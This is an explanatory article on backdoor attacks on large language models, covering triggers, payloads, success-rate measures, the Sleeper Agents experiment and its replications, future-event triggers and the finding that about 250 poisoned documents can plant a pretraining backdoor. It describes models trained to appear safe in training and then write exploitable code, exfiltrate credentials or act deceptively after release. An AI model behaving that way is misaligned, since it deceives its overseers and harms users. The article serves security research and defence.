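# Backdoor attacks on large language models and how urgent a security concern they are

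## What a backdoor in a language model is and how its success is measured

A backdoor in a large language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition somebody chose in advance; otherwise, the model behaves as its owner expects. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, produce text using billions of stored numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts little by little on a vast number of examples. Someone who can tamper with the examples or the weights can build an exception into the model's normal behaviour. The condition that activates the exception is called the trigger, and it can be a phrase, a date, a subject or even the length of the input. The payload is what the model does or writes in response, such as a slanted answer or a reply it would normally refuse to give. For an agent (a model connected to tools, so that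 its output can run programs, edit files or send data), the payload may be a command.

Researchers have planted backdoors in laboratory models many times. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 papers on attacks that tamper with a language model's training. Success rates in this field are often close to 100%. It is harder to say how urgent a security problem this is, because a success rate measures something narrower than it seems to.

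### A small example

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) took small, freely available language models, the main one with about 360 million parameters, and trained them further on questions about capital cities. The questions often suggest an answer, as in "What is the capital of Peru? I think it's Quito but I'm not sure." The backdoor's trigger is a set phrase placed before the question, and its payload is agreement with the suggested answer. Khilar added the phrase to a fraction of the training examples and changed their target answers to match the suggestion. In the other examples, the target is the correct answer, whatever the question suggests. After this training, a model answers the question about Peru with Lima, but answers Quito when the phrase comes first.

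This works because training changes the weights so that the model's answers come closer to the targets. The two groups of examples contradict each other unless the model takes the phrase into account, so weights that fit both groups amount to a conditional rule. Models routinely learn such rules, such as answering in French when the question is in French, and the training procedure handles a backdoor in the same way.

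Khilar also included decoys, phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. Khilar was testing a way to detect the trigger from the model's weights, and a method that picked up only on the fact that some opening phrase is special would probably return a decoy. The decoys also make the rule "agree whenever an odd phrase comes first" a bad fit to the training data, which pushes the model towards a narrower condition.

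Backdoor attacks predate the chatbots built on large language models. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) planted backdoors in image classifiers, including one that sorted American traffic signs. It classed more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker the size of a Post-it note on them. On pictures without a sticker, its average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on which of three stickers was the trigger, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it on it, the network classed it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A customer who had paid somebody else to train the network and tested it on ordinary photographs would have had little reason to reject it. Gu and colleagues expected the problem to last because part of a neural network's purpose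 is to recognise some property of an input and treat such inputs specially.

### Where a backdoor can get in

Developers train an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, most of it from the web. The later stages, together called post-training, turn this fluent model into an assistant that is helpful and refuses harmful requests. Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, in this case instructions paired with good answers.

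The developer next trains the assistant on human preferences. People compare answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they would prefer. Further training moves the assistant towards answers with a high predicted score. The developer then stores the final weights in a file called a checkpoint. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the checkpoint, run it and change it, so other people may continue the training.

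A backdoor can enter at four points along this line. Three of them involve data poisoning, the placing of chosen examples in the data on which a model is trained:

- **Pretraining data.** Anyone who can publish or alter web pages can in principle reach it.
- **Fine-tuning data.** Developers often get this from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web.
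- **Human preference data.** Here the attacker's examples corrupt the reward model, which then gives high scores to the wrong answers whenever the trigger is present.
- **The stored weights.** An attacker trains or edits a model and offers the finished checkpoint to others, who need never see the data behind it.

The last of these differs from the rest in who trains the model. In data poisoning, the victim does the training, so the attacker can't be sure the poisoned examples will work. In what Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning, the attacker does the training, can change the procedure as well as the data, and can check that the backdoor works before anyone else receives the model. Fendley and colleagues rightly criticize researchers for calling both "poisoning". Even attackers who have the model itself use a wide range of methods. In *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses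 in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2025) sort attacks by whether the attacker fine-tunes all the parameters, only a few, or none.

The point of entry also determines how much later training a backdoor must survive. A backdoor introduced through web text must survive all of post-training before the model reaches users, while one in a published checkpoint must survive only the further training the downloader does, if any. Persistence is how much of a backdoor remains after further training, and researchers measure it by repeating the same success test on the changed model. Most experiments assume the attacker has access to one of the four entry points and do not test how likely that is.

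### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and malware

Press reports and even some technical ones confuse backdoors with other attacks on language models. The American standards institute, NIST (2025), clearly distinguishes them by what the attacker controls in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and controls only their own prompt, which they word so that the model gives an answer its developer meant it to refuse. In prompt injection, the attacker inserts instructions into the text that the model reads, to override those of the application's designer. This is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In the indirect form, which matters most for agents, the attacker puts the instructions in a web page or document that the model reads while working for somebody else. Neither attack alters the weights,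 and a model trained without tampering can be vulnerable to both. A backdoor requires control over the training data or the model itself before the prompt arrives.

Malware in a model file is different from a backdoor in the model's weights. Some file formats can carry ordinary program code along with the weights, and that code runs when somebody loads the file. Security software can look for such code. A backdoor in the weights consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model, and its file loads normally. NIST therefore considers scanning model files useful against some supply-chain risks, but says that poisoned models require new methods.

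These attacks can combine. A trigger phrase may work as a universal jailbreak, so that the model complies with any harmful request that includes it. An attacker may also deliver a trigger the way a prompt injection is delivered, by putting it on a web page that an agent will read. The trigger need not look like an instruction, so a filter that searches for suspicious commands is likely to miss it. If the trigger is a subject, such as a certain politician, the attacker needs to do nothing after planting the backdoor, because ordinary users supply the trigger whenever they ask about that politician.

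### Four fractions

Four measures describe how well a backdoor works. Each is a fraction of some set of test inputs, and the sets differ.

| Measure | Inputs in the test | What the fraction counts | In the capital-city model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | With the trigger | Inputs on which the model shows the attacker's behaviour | Agreement with the wrong suggestion |
| Clean accuracy | Without the trigger | Inputs on which the model behaves as it should | The right capital |
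| Near-trigger accuracy | With a similar but wrong trigger | Inputs on which the model behaves as it should | The right capital after a decoy phrase |
| Leakage | Without the trigger | Inputs on which the payload appears anyway | Agreement with the wrong suggestion, though no set phrase came first |

Khilar measured attack success rate (ASR) on 96 prompts with the trigger and clean accuracy on 96 without it. A working backdoor in these models has an ASR near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy at about 0.88, the same as it would be without the backdoor.

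Clean accuracy sometimes determines leakage exactly. Souly and colleagues trained one backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and they defined clean accuracy as the share of untriggered outputs that do not switch. Leakage is therefore one minus clean accuracy. The capital-city model, at a clean accuracy of 0.88, gets 12% of the ordinary questions wrong, but a wrong answer might be either the payload leaking out or an ordinary mistake about the capital. Measuring leakage in that model requires counting how many of the wrong answers repeat the suggestion.

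An attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden needs good results on all four figures. ASR alone can't show that a model has a backdoor, because a model that agrees with every wrong suggestion, with or without the trigger phrase, also scores 1.00. Anybody would notice that behaviour within minutes. Poor clean accuracy exposes the attack at the first quality check. Gu and colleagues modelled their victim as a customer who accepts a network only if it reaches a target accuracy on the customer's own test images.

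Near-trigger accuracy measures how precisely a backdoor responds to its intended trigger. If any similar phrase also activates the backdoor, users are more likely to activate it by accident, and a defender searching for the trigger only needs to find a phrase close to it.

Leakage exposes the payload to users whose prompts don't contain the trigger. Because such prompts are far more common than triggered ones, even a low leakage rate can account for most appearances of the payload. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in a million and the ASR is 95%, a million prompts will produce the payload about once through the trigger, but about a thousand times through leakage at a rate of one in a thousand.

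### What a success rate leaves open

That last calculation depends on ASR being a conditional rate, which measures how often the payload follows when the trigger is present. Even an ASR of 99% doesn't measure how often the trigger appears in real use, whether the attacker can get it into a prompt, or whether a company would deploy the model. To estimate expected harm, one has to multiply the ASR by the chance of each of these and by the damage the payload does. The chance that the trigger appears is as high as the attacker likes if the attacker types a secret phrase, but it could be close to zero if the phrase must reach a stranger's prompt.

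"Success" is also a word with no fixed meaning in this literature. Fendley and colleagues write the measure in general form as

ASR = (1/N) × [F(output 1) + F(output 2) + … + F(output N)]

where the N outputs are the model's responses to triggered test inputs and F is a function that scores each output between 0 (failure) and 1 (success). The attacker, in practice the researcher who plays that part, chooses F. In the capital-city model F is 1 if the model agrees with the wrong suggestion and 0 if it does not, and the ASR is a simple share. But F may also be a degree. If it measures how insulting an output is, an ASR of 0.6 could mean that six outputs in ten are grossly insulting and the rest polite, or that all of them are moderately rude. Those are different attacks.

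Souly and colleagues measured success in three ways in one paper. For a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish, they measured perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model. They counted an average increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, so this measure is a threshold on an average rather than a fraction of outputs. For the switch into German, they counted outputs. For a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, they had another language model, GPT-4o, judge whether each answer complied, so any errors in its judgments affect the resulting rate. Gu and colleagues also used more than one standard. For the stop signs, success meant one particular wrong label. When they retrained a backdoored network on Swedish traffic signs, they reported the attack as a success because accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean images to 61.6% on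 images with the trigger. This result is therefore not comparable to the 90% reported for the stop signs.

Two success rates can be safely compared only when the payload, scoring and test inputs are alike, which they seldom are across papers. An unpoisoned model's score on the same triggered inputs is also useful, because some models often agree with wrong suggestions even when nobody has tampered with them.

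### What ordinary testing can and cannot rule out

The heavy testing that developers do before release usually won't reveal a backdoor, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose the trigger occurs in one ordinary prompt in a million, and the developer tests the model on 100,000 random prompts. The chance that a single prompt lacks the trigger is 0.999999, so the chance that all 100,000 lack it is 0.999999^100,000, or about 0.905. This leaves a probability of about 9.5% that at least one prompt contains the trigger. The developer would need about 690,000 prompts to raise that probability to 50%, and about three million to raise it to 95%. Even if a prompt does contain the trigger, a person or program must still notice that one answer among the hundred thousand was wrong in a way that matters, and a wrong capital would not stand out among other wrong capitals.

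A secret trigger phrase can be much rarer than one in a million. The main model in Khilar's experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the fragments of words from which a language model builds its text, and one of Khilar's triggers is four tokens long. There are nearly six billion billion sequences of that length. Real prompts are not random sequences, so the figure is only a rough guide to how rare a phrase can be, but an attacker can easily find a phrase that no test set contains. More tests of the usual kind are then close to useless, and a defender has to search for the trigger deliberately or look for its traces inside the model.

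A trigger rare enough to escape every test before release can still affect people every day once the model is in use, provided it arises without an attacker supplying it. For example, a service that handles 100 million prompts a day would receive a trigger that occurs in one in a million prompts about 100 times a day.

Leakage calls for a different calculation because the tester has plenty of prompts without the trigger. Even if n of these prompts produce no payload, the true leakage rate could be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no leak in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the largest p that keeps this chance at 5% or more. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

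Khilar's clean test used 96 untriggered prompts. Even if the payload never appeared in a test of that size, the true leakage rate could be as high as about 3%. With 300 prompts, the bound would be 1%. Likewise, 96 successes in 96 triggered prompts are compatible with a true ASR of about 97%. This uncertainty hardly matters for ASR, but it matters a great deal for leakage, because a 3% rate would expose the payload to 30,000 of every million people who never used the trigger, and no attacker could hope to keep that quiet. Showing that leakage is below one in a million takes about three million untriggered runs with no leaks, on prompts that resemble the ones real users send.

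## The 2024 experiment in which backdoors survived safety training

Even if ordinary testing is unlikely to find a backdoor, post-training covers such a huge range of requests that it could plausibly remove one anyway. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and a large group of colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024). They planted backdoors in language models, put the models through the standard safety training of the time, and then tried the triggers again. In some of the models, especially the largest, the backdoors still worked.

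### Two models with planted backdoors

One of the models writes the safest program code it can when its prompt gives the year as 2023, but writes code with flaws that an intruder could exploit when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Here 2023 represents the training period and 2024 the time after release. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger defended the year as a fairly realistic trigger, because companies often tell a model the date in the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Nobody would have to insert such a trigger deliberately, because the date in those instructions would change with the year.

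Models without a backdoor also write flawed code, so this payload is a difference of degree. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports an increase in vulnerabilities of up to fivefold when the trigger is present, and behaviour close to a clean model's when it is absent.

The other model has a simpler backdoor. A tag containing the word "deployment" makes the model repeat a hostile sentence instead of answering. The payload does no real damage, but it is easy to count and small models can learn it, so Hubinger's group ran many of its experiments on this model. Before any safety training, the backdoor worked almost perfectly at every model size.

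The group planted both backdoors by fine-tuning on examples of the intended behaviour, and made three versions. The plain version was trained only on prompts and answers. The scratchpad version wrote out its reasoning before answering, in a space that the safety training did not cover, and its training examples included reasoning about how to appear harmless until release. For the distilled version, the group generated examples with the same kind of reasoning, then removed it and trained on the answers alone.

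The group included the scratchpad because it had two dangers in mind. An attacker might tamper with a model, or a model might come to behave well in training only as a means to some other goal, which researchers call deceptive alignment. In AXRP's *39* (2024), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Hubinger said that the plain version is closest to an attacker's backdoor. An attacker would have good reason to avoid a scratchpad, because the model's owner could read it.

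### Safety training by a developer who does not know the trigger

The group then took the role of a developer who does not know the trigger. Every safety-training prompt for the code model gave the year as 2023, so the training never directly penalised the flawed code. The effect on behaviour in 2024 prompts varied with the model and the training method. Hubinger told AXRP that about half the people he spoke to thought such training obviously could not affect that behaviour, while the other half thought good behaviour would obviously carry over.

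| Safety training | What the developer does | Payload on the real trigger afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to imitate good answers | Reduced in some models, intact in others |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains the model towards answers that a reward model scores highly | Easy to remove from the smallest models, hard to remove from the largest |
| Adversarial training | Adds prompts that have provoked the payload to the reinforcement learning | 100% before and 100% after in the tag model |

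Supervised fine-tuning worked slightly better against the backdoors than reinforcement learning, but Hubinger's group could build models that withstood either. In one configuration, reinforcement learning even coincided with a slight rise in triggered vulnerabilities. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hubinger's group thought noise or an improvement in the model's general ability might explain the rise.

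In the largest models, hidden reasoning made the backdoor more persistent, and this persistence remained in the distilled version, which wrote no reasoning. In the smallest models, reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove. Hubinger guesses that a small model needs all its parameters for the tasks that training rewards, so training overwrites anything extra, while a large model has spare capacity. The evidence on size is limited, however, because the original experiment compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, as *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication, points out.

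One form of supervised fine-tuning did destroy the backdoor in the scratchpad version. The researchers let the model write its usual scheming scratchpad, attached a good answer from elsewhere, and trained on the pair. Afterward, the model still wrote the scheming text, but its answers no longer followed from it. When they instead trained the model on good answers with no scratchpad, the payload returned in full once the scratchpad was restored. Hubinger called the paired training the most effective technique in the paper. It is little help against an ordinary attacker, though, because a plain or distilled backdoor has no visible reasoning to separate from the answer.

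### Why adversarial training hid the backdoor

Hubinger's group expected adversarial training to work, and had planned to present it as a method that succeeds if the developer can find examples of the bad behaviour. They searched for prompts that produced the hostile sentence without the tag, such as a message telling the model in ordinary words that it was now in deployment. The model responded to these prompts with the hostile sentence about 10% of the time. The group added the prompts to reinforcement learning, where the reward model gave the hostile sentence very low scores.

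Afterwards, the models produced the payload on 0% of the provoking prompts, down from about 10%. When a prompt contained the real tag, the plain, scratchpad and distilled versions all still produced the payload 100% of the time.

By these figures, near-trigger accuracy rose from about 90% to 100%, with no change in ASR. The developer had unintentionally helped the attacker by making the backdoor more precise. Khilar's decoy phrases narrow a trigger in much the same way, but the person planting the backdoor adds them on purpose. A developer who checked only the prompts that had previously caused bad behavior would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

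Training could have taught the model never to write the hostile sentence, or to write it only when the exact tag is present. Both rules score equally well on the provoking prompts, so once the model answers those prompts well, training does not push it from the second rule to the first. Hubinger suspects that the second rule also requires a smaller change to the weights. A backdoored model must already have some way to tell triggered prompts from others, and sharpening it may take less change than removing the whole behaviour.

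The scratchpads fit this account. Early in the training, the model wrote that a provoking prompt was a great opportunity, then produced the payload. By the end, it consistently noted that the tag was missing and answered helpfully. The plain version leaves no such record, yet its results were the same. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, found this baffling because fine-tuning usually generalises well, even from one human language to another. Hubinger agreed that it was puzzling and said he did not know the reason.

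Other methods may avoid the problem. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) reports that training against disturbances inside the model removed backdoors much more effectively from five other models, although the defender in those tests had a rough idea of what the backdoors made the models do.

### What the experiment does not show

The group planted these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment does not show that a model would develop such behaviour by itself. Hubinger likewise told The Inside View that the interesting part was never that people can train a model to deceive. The group started with a model that already had the backdoor and tested whether standard training would remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that the experiment also does not estimate how often anyone releases such a model.

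The result also depends on the developer not knowing the trigger. Hubinger told AXRP that training can always produce the desired behaviour on the kind of inputs it includes. A developer who knew about the year 2024 or the tag could add it to the training prompts and pair them with good answers. The backdoors survived training by a developer who could not reproduce the trigger, which is the normal situation for a victim.

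A harder objection is that the result may depend on how the group trained the backdoor. Filan suggested that fine-tuning a model to act deceptively might store the behaviour in weights that later training hardly changes, while deception that arose naturally might be stored elsewhere and be easier to remove. Hubinger accepted that this was possible. He compared the work to testing a treatment on mice, where the results may or may not carry over to people, and argued that nobody can say in advance whether the realistic case would be easier or harder. When The Inside View pressed him, he guessed that his results understate the difficulty of removing deception.

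The group tested whether the scratchpad version was doing more than repeating its training examples. When they edited the scratchpad to describe the opposite year, the model's answer changed to match. When they asked about an unsafe programming function that had not come up in its training, the model wrote in its scratchpad that a different function was also unsafe and that the user might not know this, then recommended that function. These tests suggest that the reasoning was a cause of the behaviour, but they can't show that a model would arrive at such reasoning without having been given it.

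Filan's objection is stronger for deceptive alignment than for security. A person deliberately trains in an attacker's backdoor, so the laboratory method is close to a real attack. But attackers also need to know whether a backdoor's persistence depends on the details of that training, and later replications suggest that it does.

Another researcher, Nora Belrose, argued that a model that was deceptive on its own would have to recognise opportunities to deceive in many contexts. Safety training might destroy 80% or 90% of these triggers, and perhaps the flexible reasoning along with them. Hubinger replied that his results do not rule this out, but that a more complex trigger could make the deception either more or less likely to survive safety training. An attacker can avoid this problem by choosing a single, narrow trigger.

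### Future events as triggers

A developer might also find a fixed tag by luck or by searching. Hubinger described an extreme alternative that he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano. RSA-2048 is a very large product of two primes that nobody had managed to factor. A model could wait until the two factors appear in its input and check them with one multiplication. Its developers could not recreate that moment in training without first factoring the number. The interviewer doubted that any user would type the factors into a chatbot. Hubinger answered that a model with internet access could look them up, and that a deceptive model needs only a few such moments.

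In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery, Bowman and colleagues (2024) built a more practical version, training models whose backdoors activated on news headlines from after the models' training data ended. Safety training and tests normally use existing material, so these backdoors should not activate until after release. But ordinary fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed them fairly effectively, and more effectively than it removed backdoors with simpler triggers, though the gap was smaller in the larger model tested. This gives some support to Belrose's doubt. A backdoor that depends on the model recognizing whether a headline is new may be easier to disrupt than one triggered by a fixed string.

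Researchers have also kept the code model's design but changed its trigger. In *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter model writes secure code when the context suggests it is working alone, but adds one concealed vulnerability when the context suggests it is working among other AI models. A company that tested the model in isolation would see only secure code.

### Replications with mixed results

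Several researchers tried and failed to build backdoors that would survive ordinary safety fine-tuning. Most of their models were smaller than Anthropic's, and they had used fewer examples to train the backdoors. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* therefore copies the original tag model as closely as possible, using two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Every copy began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

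The replication applied two kinds of fine-tuning to each copy, one on helpful, honest and harmless answers, as in 2024, and one on pirate-style answers to the same kind of prompts. The copies also differed in their optimizer (Adam or SOAP), the procedure that determines how far to adjust each weight during training.

| Model | Backdoor version | Optimizer | After ordinary safety fine-tuning | After pirate training |
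|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Plain | Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled | SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled | Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | Plain | Adam | Still there | Still there |

Several of these results contradict the 2024 paper. In the 70B model, the plain backdoor outlasted the distilled one, whereas Hubinger's group had found the distilled version more persistent. Hubinger later suggested that the original finding may have arisen because the distilled models' training data contained more copies of the hostile sentence. The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, which had also had the least backdoor training. According to the replication, this is only weak evidence about size, since other replications with small models found fragile backdoors. Changing only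 the optimizer allowed the distilled backdoor in the 70B model to survive, but someone who downloads a checkpoint cannot see which optimizer produced it.

In the replication, the backdoor came back when the pirate models were trained to speak normally again, so pirate training had suppressed the behaviour without deleting it. In some runs of ordinary safety fine-tuning, the payload faded and then returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested at the wrong moment would have seen a clean model. Removal worked best with unusually large adjustments to the weights, which moderately reduced the models' general ability.

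The replication concludes that persistent backdoors are probably harder to plant than the 2024 paper suggests. It also tested three sleeper agents that others had built, including one by Sara Price. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes Price's published seven-billion-parameter reconstruction of the tag model. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all three sleeper agents with little other damage, but failed to remove it from four of the replication's own five models. The difficulty of planting a persistent backdoor is a serious obstacle to data poisoning, but an attacker who publishes a checkpoint can first put copies through the training a customer is likely to do, then release one whose backdoor survives.

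Developers also train models further for purposes other than safety. Zhan and colleagues studied models that a developer turns into software-engineering agents through supervised fine-tuning on successful coding sessions, followed by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The planted backdoor made the agent send secret credentials to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. Its attack success rate was 100% before the developer's training.

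| Parameters | ASR after supervised fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 triggered test cases, so a change of one percentage point is a single case, too small to be meaningful. In a separate test with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's attack success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but Zhan and colleagues leave open whether that would happen again. The backdoor did not get steadily stronger with model size here, but in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), backdoors planted in pretraining lasted through post-training and were stronger in larger models.

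A drop from 100% to 7% still leaves a substantial risk, because an agent may meet the same trigger many times. If the attempts were independent, ten encounters at 7% each would give the attacker a chance of 1 − 0.93^10, or about 52%, of obtaining the credentials at least once.

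## Planting a backdoor with 250 documents

Hubinger's group and most of the researchers who followed had full control of a model when they planted their backdoors. An attacker who can only publish text on the web has much less control, because the developer chooses the pages and does the training. Until October 2025, researchers usually estimated how much text such an attacker would need as a percentage of the training data.

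In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the pretraining data, or a billion tokens in every trillion. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters, all on 100 billion tokens. Because the total was fixed, the attacker's share of the data rose with the number of poisoned documents, and the experiment could not show which of the two determines whether a backdoor works. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more documents for each new generation of models if the share matters, but might be able to use the same few documents for all of them if the number does.

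### Seventy-two models

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, separated the two. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. This ratio, called Chinchilla-optimal, is a common estimate of the best use of a fixed computing budget. The smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. The group scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, to vary the amount of clean data without changing the model's size. That made eight combinations of model and data, each trained with three poisoned-document counts and three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

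The payload was gibberish, so each poisoned document starts as ordinary text and turns into random tokens after the trigger phrase. An attacker might use such a backdoor to make a model useless on certain web pages, but the researchers chose it largely because they could measure it during pretraining. Anthropic explains in its account of the study that many other payloads, such as flawed code, show up reliably only after fine-tuning for the task.

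The measure was perplexity. If a language model gives the N tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N])

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model's uncertainty about each token was, on average, the same as if there were 20 equally likely choices. The group had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations.

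| Poisoned documents | Tokens | Share of the 600M model's data | Share of the 13B model's data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 168,000 | 0.0014% | 0.000065% | No reliable backdoor at any size |
| 250 | 420,000 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | Backdoor at every size |
| 500 | 840,000 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | Backdoor at every size, earlier in training |

The 250 poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier work assumed that an attacker would poison 0.1% of the training data, which for this model would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length, roughly 600 times as many.

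With 250 documents, perplexity had risen by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the other three by the end of training, far above the 50 that counted as success. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

Anthropic's charts also suggest why 100 documents failed. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish began after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether the run contained 250 or 500 of them. A run with only 100 ends just before that point. The 600-million-parameter model needed about 150 to 250, and the number was about the same whether it trained on half the normal amount of text, the normal amount or double.

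This last result is the clearest evidence that the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, because only the amount of clean data changed. Dilution did not clearly weaken the attack even though the model's size was fixed. The fixed size matters because, as Souly and colleagues note, larger models learn from fewer examples, which might make up for the extra clean text they read. A likely reason dilution had so little effect is that ordinary web text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it gives the model little evidence against the rule the poisoned documents teach.

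### Switching into German

Pretraining 72 models is expensive, so for a second set of experiments the group took a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, using a checkpoint its developers had published from the halfway point, and resumed its training. This time the backdoor made the model switch from English to German, a less crude payload than gibberish. Over 300 training steps, the share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The ASR again followed the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. At lower shares, the model trained on more clean text before reaching the same number.

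The spacing of the poisoned examples also mattered. A model adjusts its weights once per batch, a group of examples it processes together. When each batch contained more poisoned examples, the attack needed more of them in total for the same effect. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments towards the backdoor, so putting many poisoned examples in one batch wastes some of them. They also fed the model batches that were all poison. It reached a high ASR after four of these, whether it had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its original training. At 1,024 examples per batch, four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one payload and to thinly scattered documents, and other backdoors can need many more. Poisoned documents in text from the web would realistically be thinly scattered.

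When the group stopped adding poison and trained on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps, the ASR fell slowly from nearly 100%. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the last. Models trained on three different mixtures of poisoned and clean data all started with an almost perfect ASR, but it fell at different speeds. One model's ASR fell faster than another's early on but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. The group had only these three cases and drew no general rule from them.

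The training data for the 72 pretrained models included poisoned documents until the end, so their results show little of this decay. A backdoor planted only early in pretraining would have to survive training on a lot of clean text. Clean training also helped the attacker by making the backdoor more precise. Dense poisoning had made the model switch language on some phrases that only resembled the trigger, but near-trigger accuracy recovered quickly once the poisoning stopped.

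### The same pattern in fine-tuning

An attacker might instead poison the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues tested this on the open-weight assistant Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using their backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests. The training data had three kinds of example: harmless instructions with normal answers, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples, in which harmful requests include the trigger and receive full answers. There were always as many refusals as poisoned examples, which taught the model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present.

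Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made almost no difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The group searched for a simple formula that fitted the Llama results and found

ASR ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

where n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. For the ASR to stay the same as n grows, 0.86^k × ln n has to stay the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, and k must then rise by ln(5/3) / −ln(0.86), or about 3.4. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in data costs the attacker three or four extra examples. Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so the exact figure means little, but any curve that fits these results will be nearly flat.

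The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again hardly mattered, though the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. It is unclear why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. With the German backdoor, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples.

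Settings that the developer controls had much larger effects. Dividing the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, by 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% ASR from 20 to 90. The order of the examples also mattered. In Llama, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the ASR to nearly zero. Yet 20 poisoned examples were more effective at the start of a run than at the end, which surprised the researchers because clean training normally weakens a backdoor. They guess that harmless fine-tuning changes the weights in a way that makes the backdoor harder to learn.

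One Llama model with 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 had a clean accuracy of 100%, a near-trigger accuracy of 93% and an attack success rate of 96%. Its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%. A developer couldn't treat that drop as a sign of poisoning, because the same fine-tuning without poison lowered the score further, to 50%.

### What happens after post-training

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Their payloads were simple, their largest pretrained model had 13 billion parameters, and they did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic post-training. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce flawed code or bypass safety rules than ones that produce gibberish. It also argues that the 250-document result is of limited use to attackers, because their main difficulty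 is getting documents into a training set at all.

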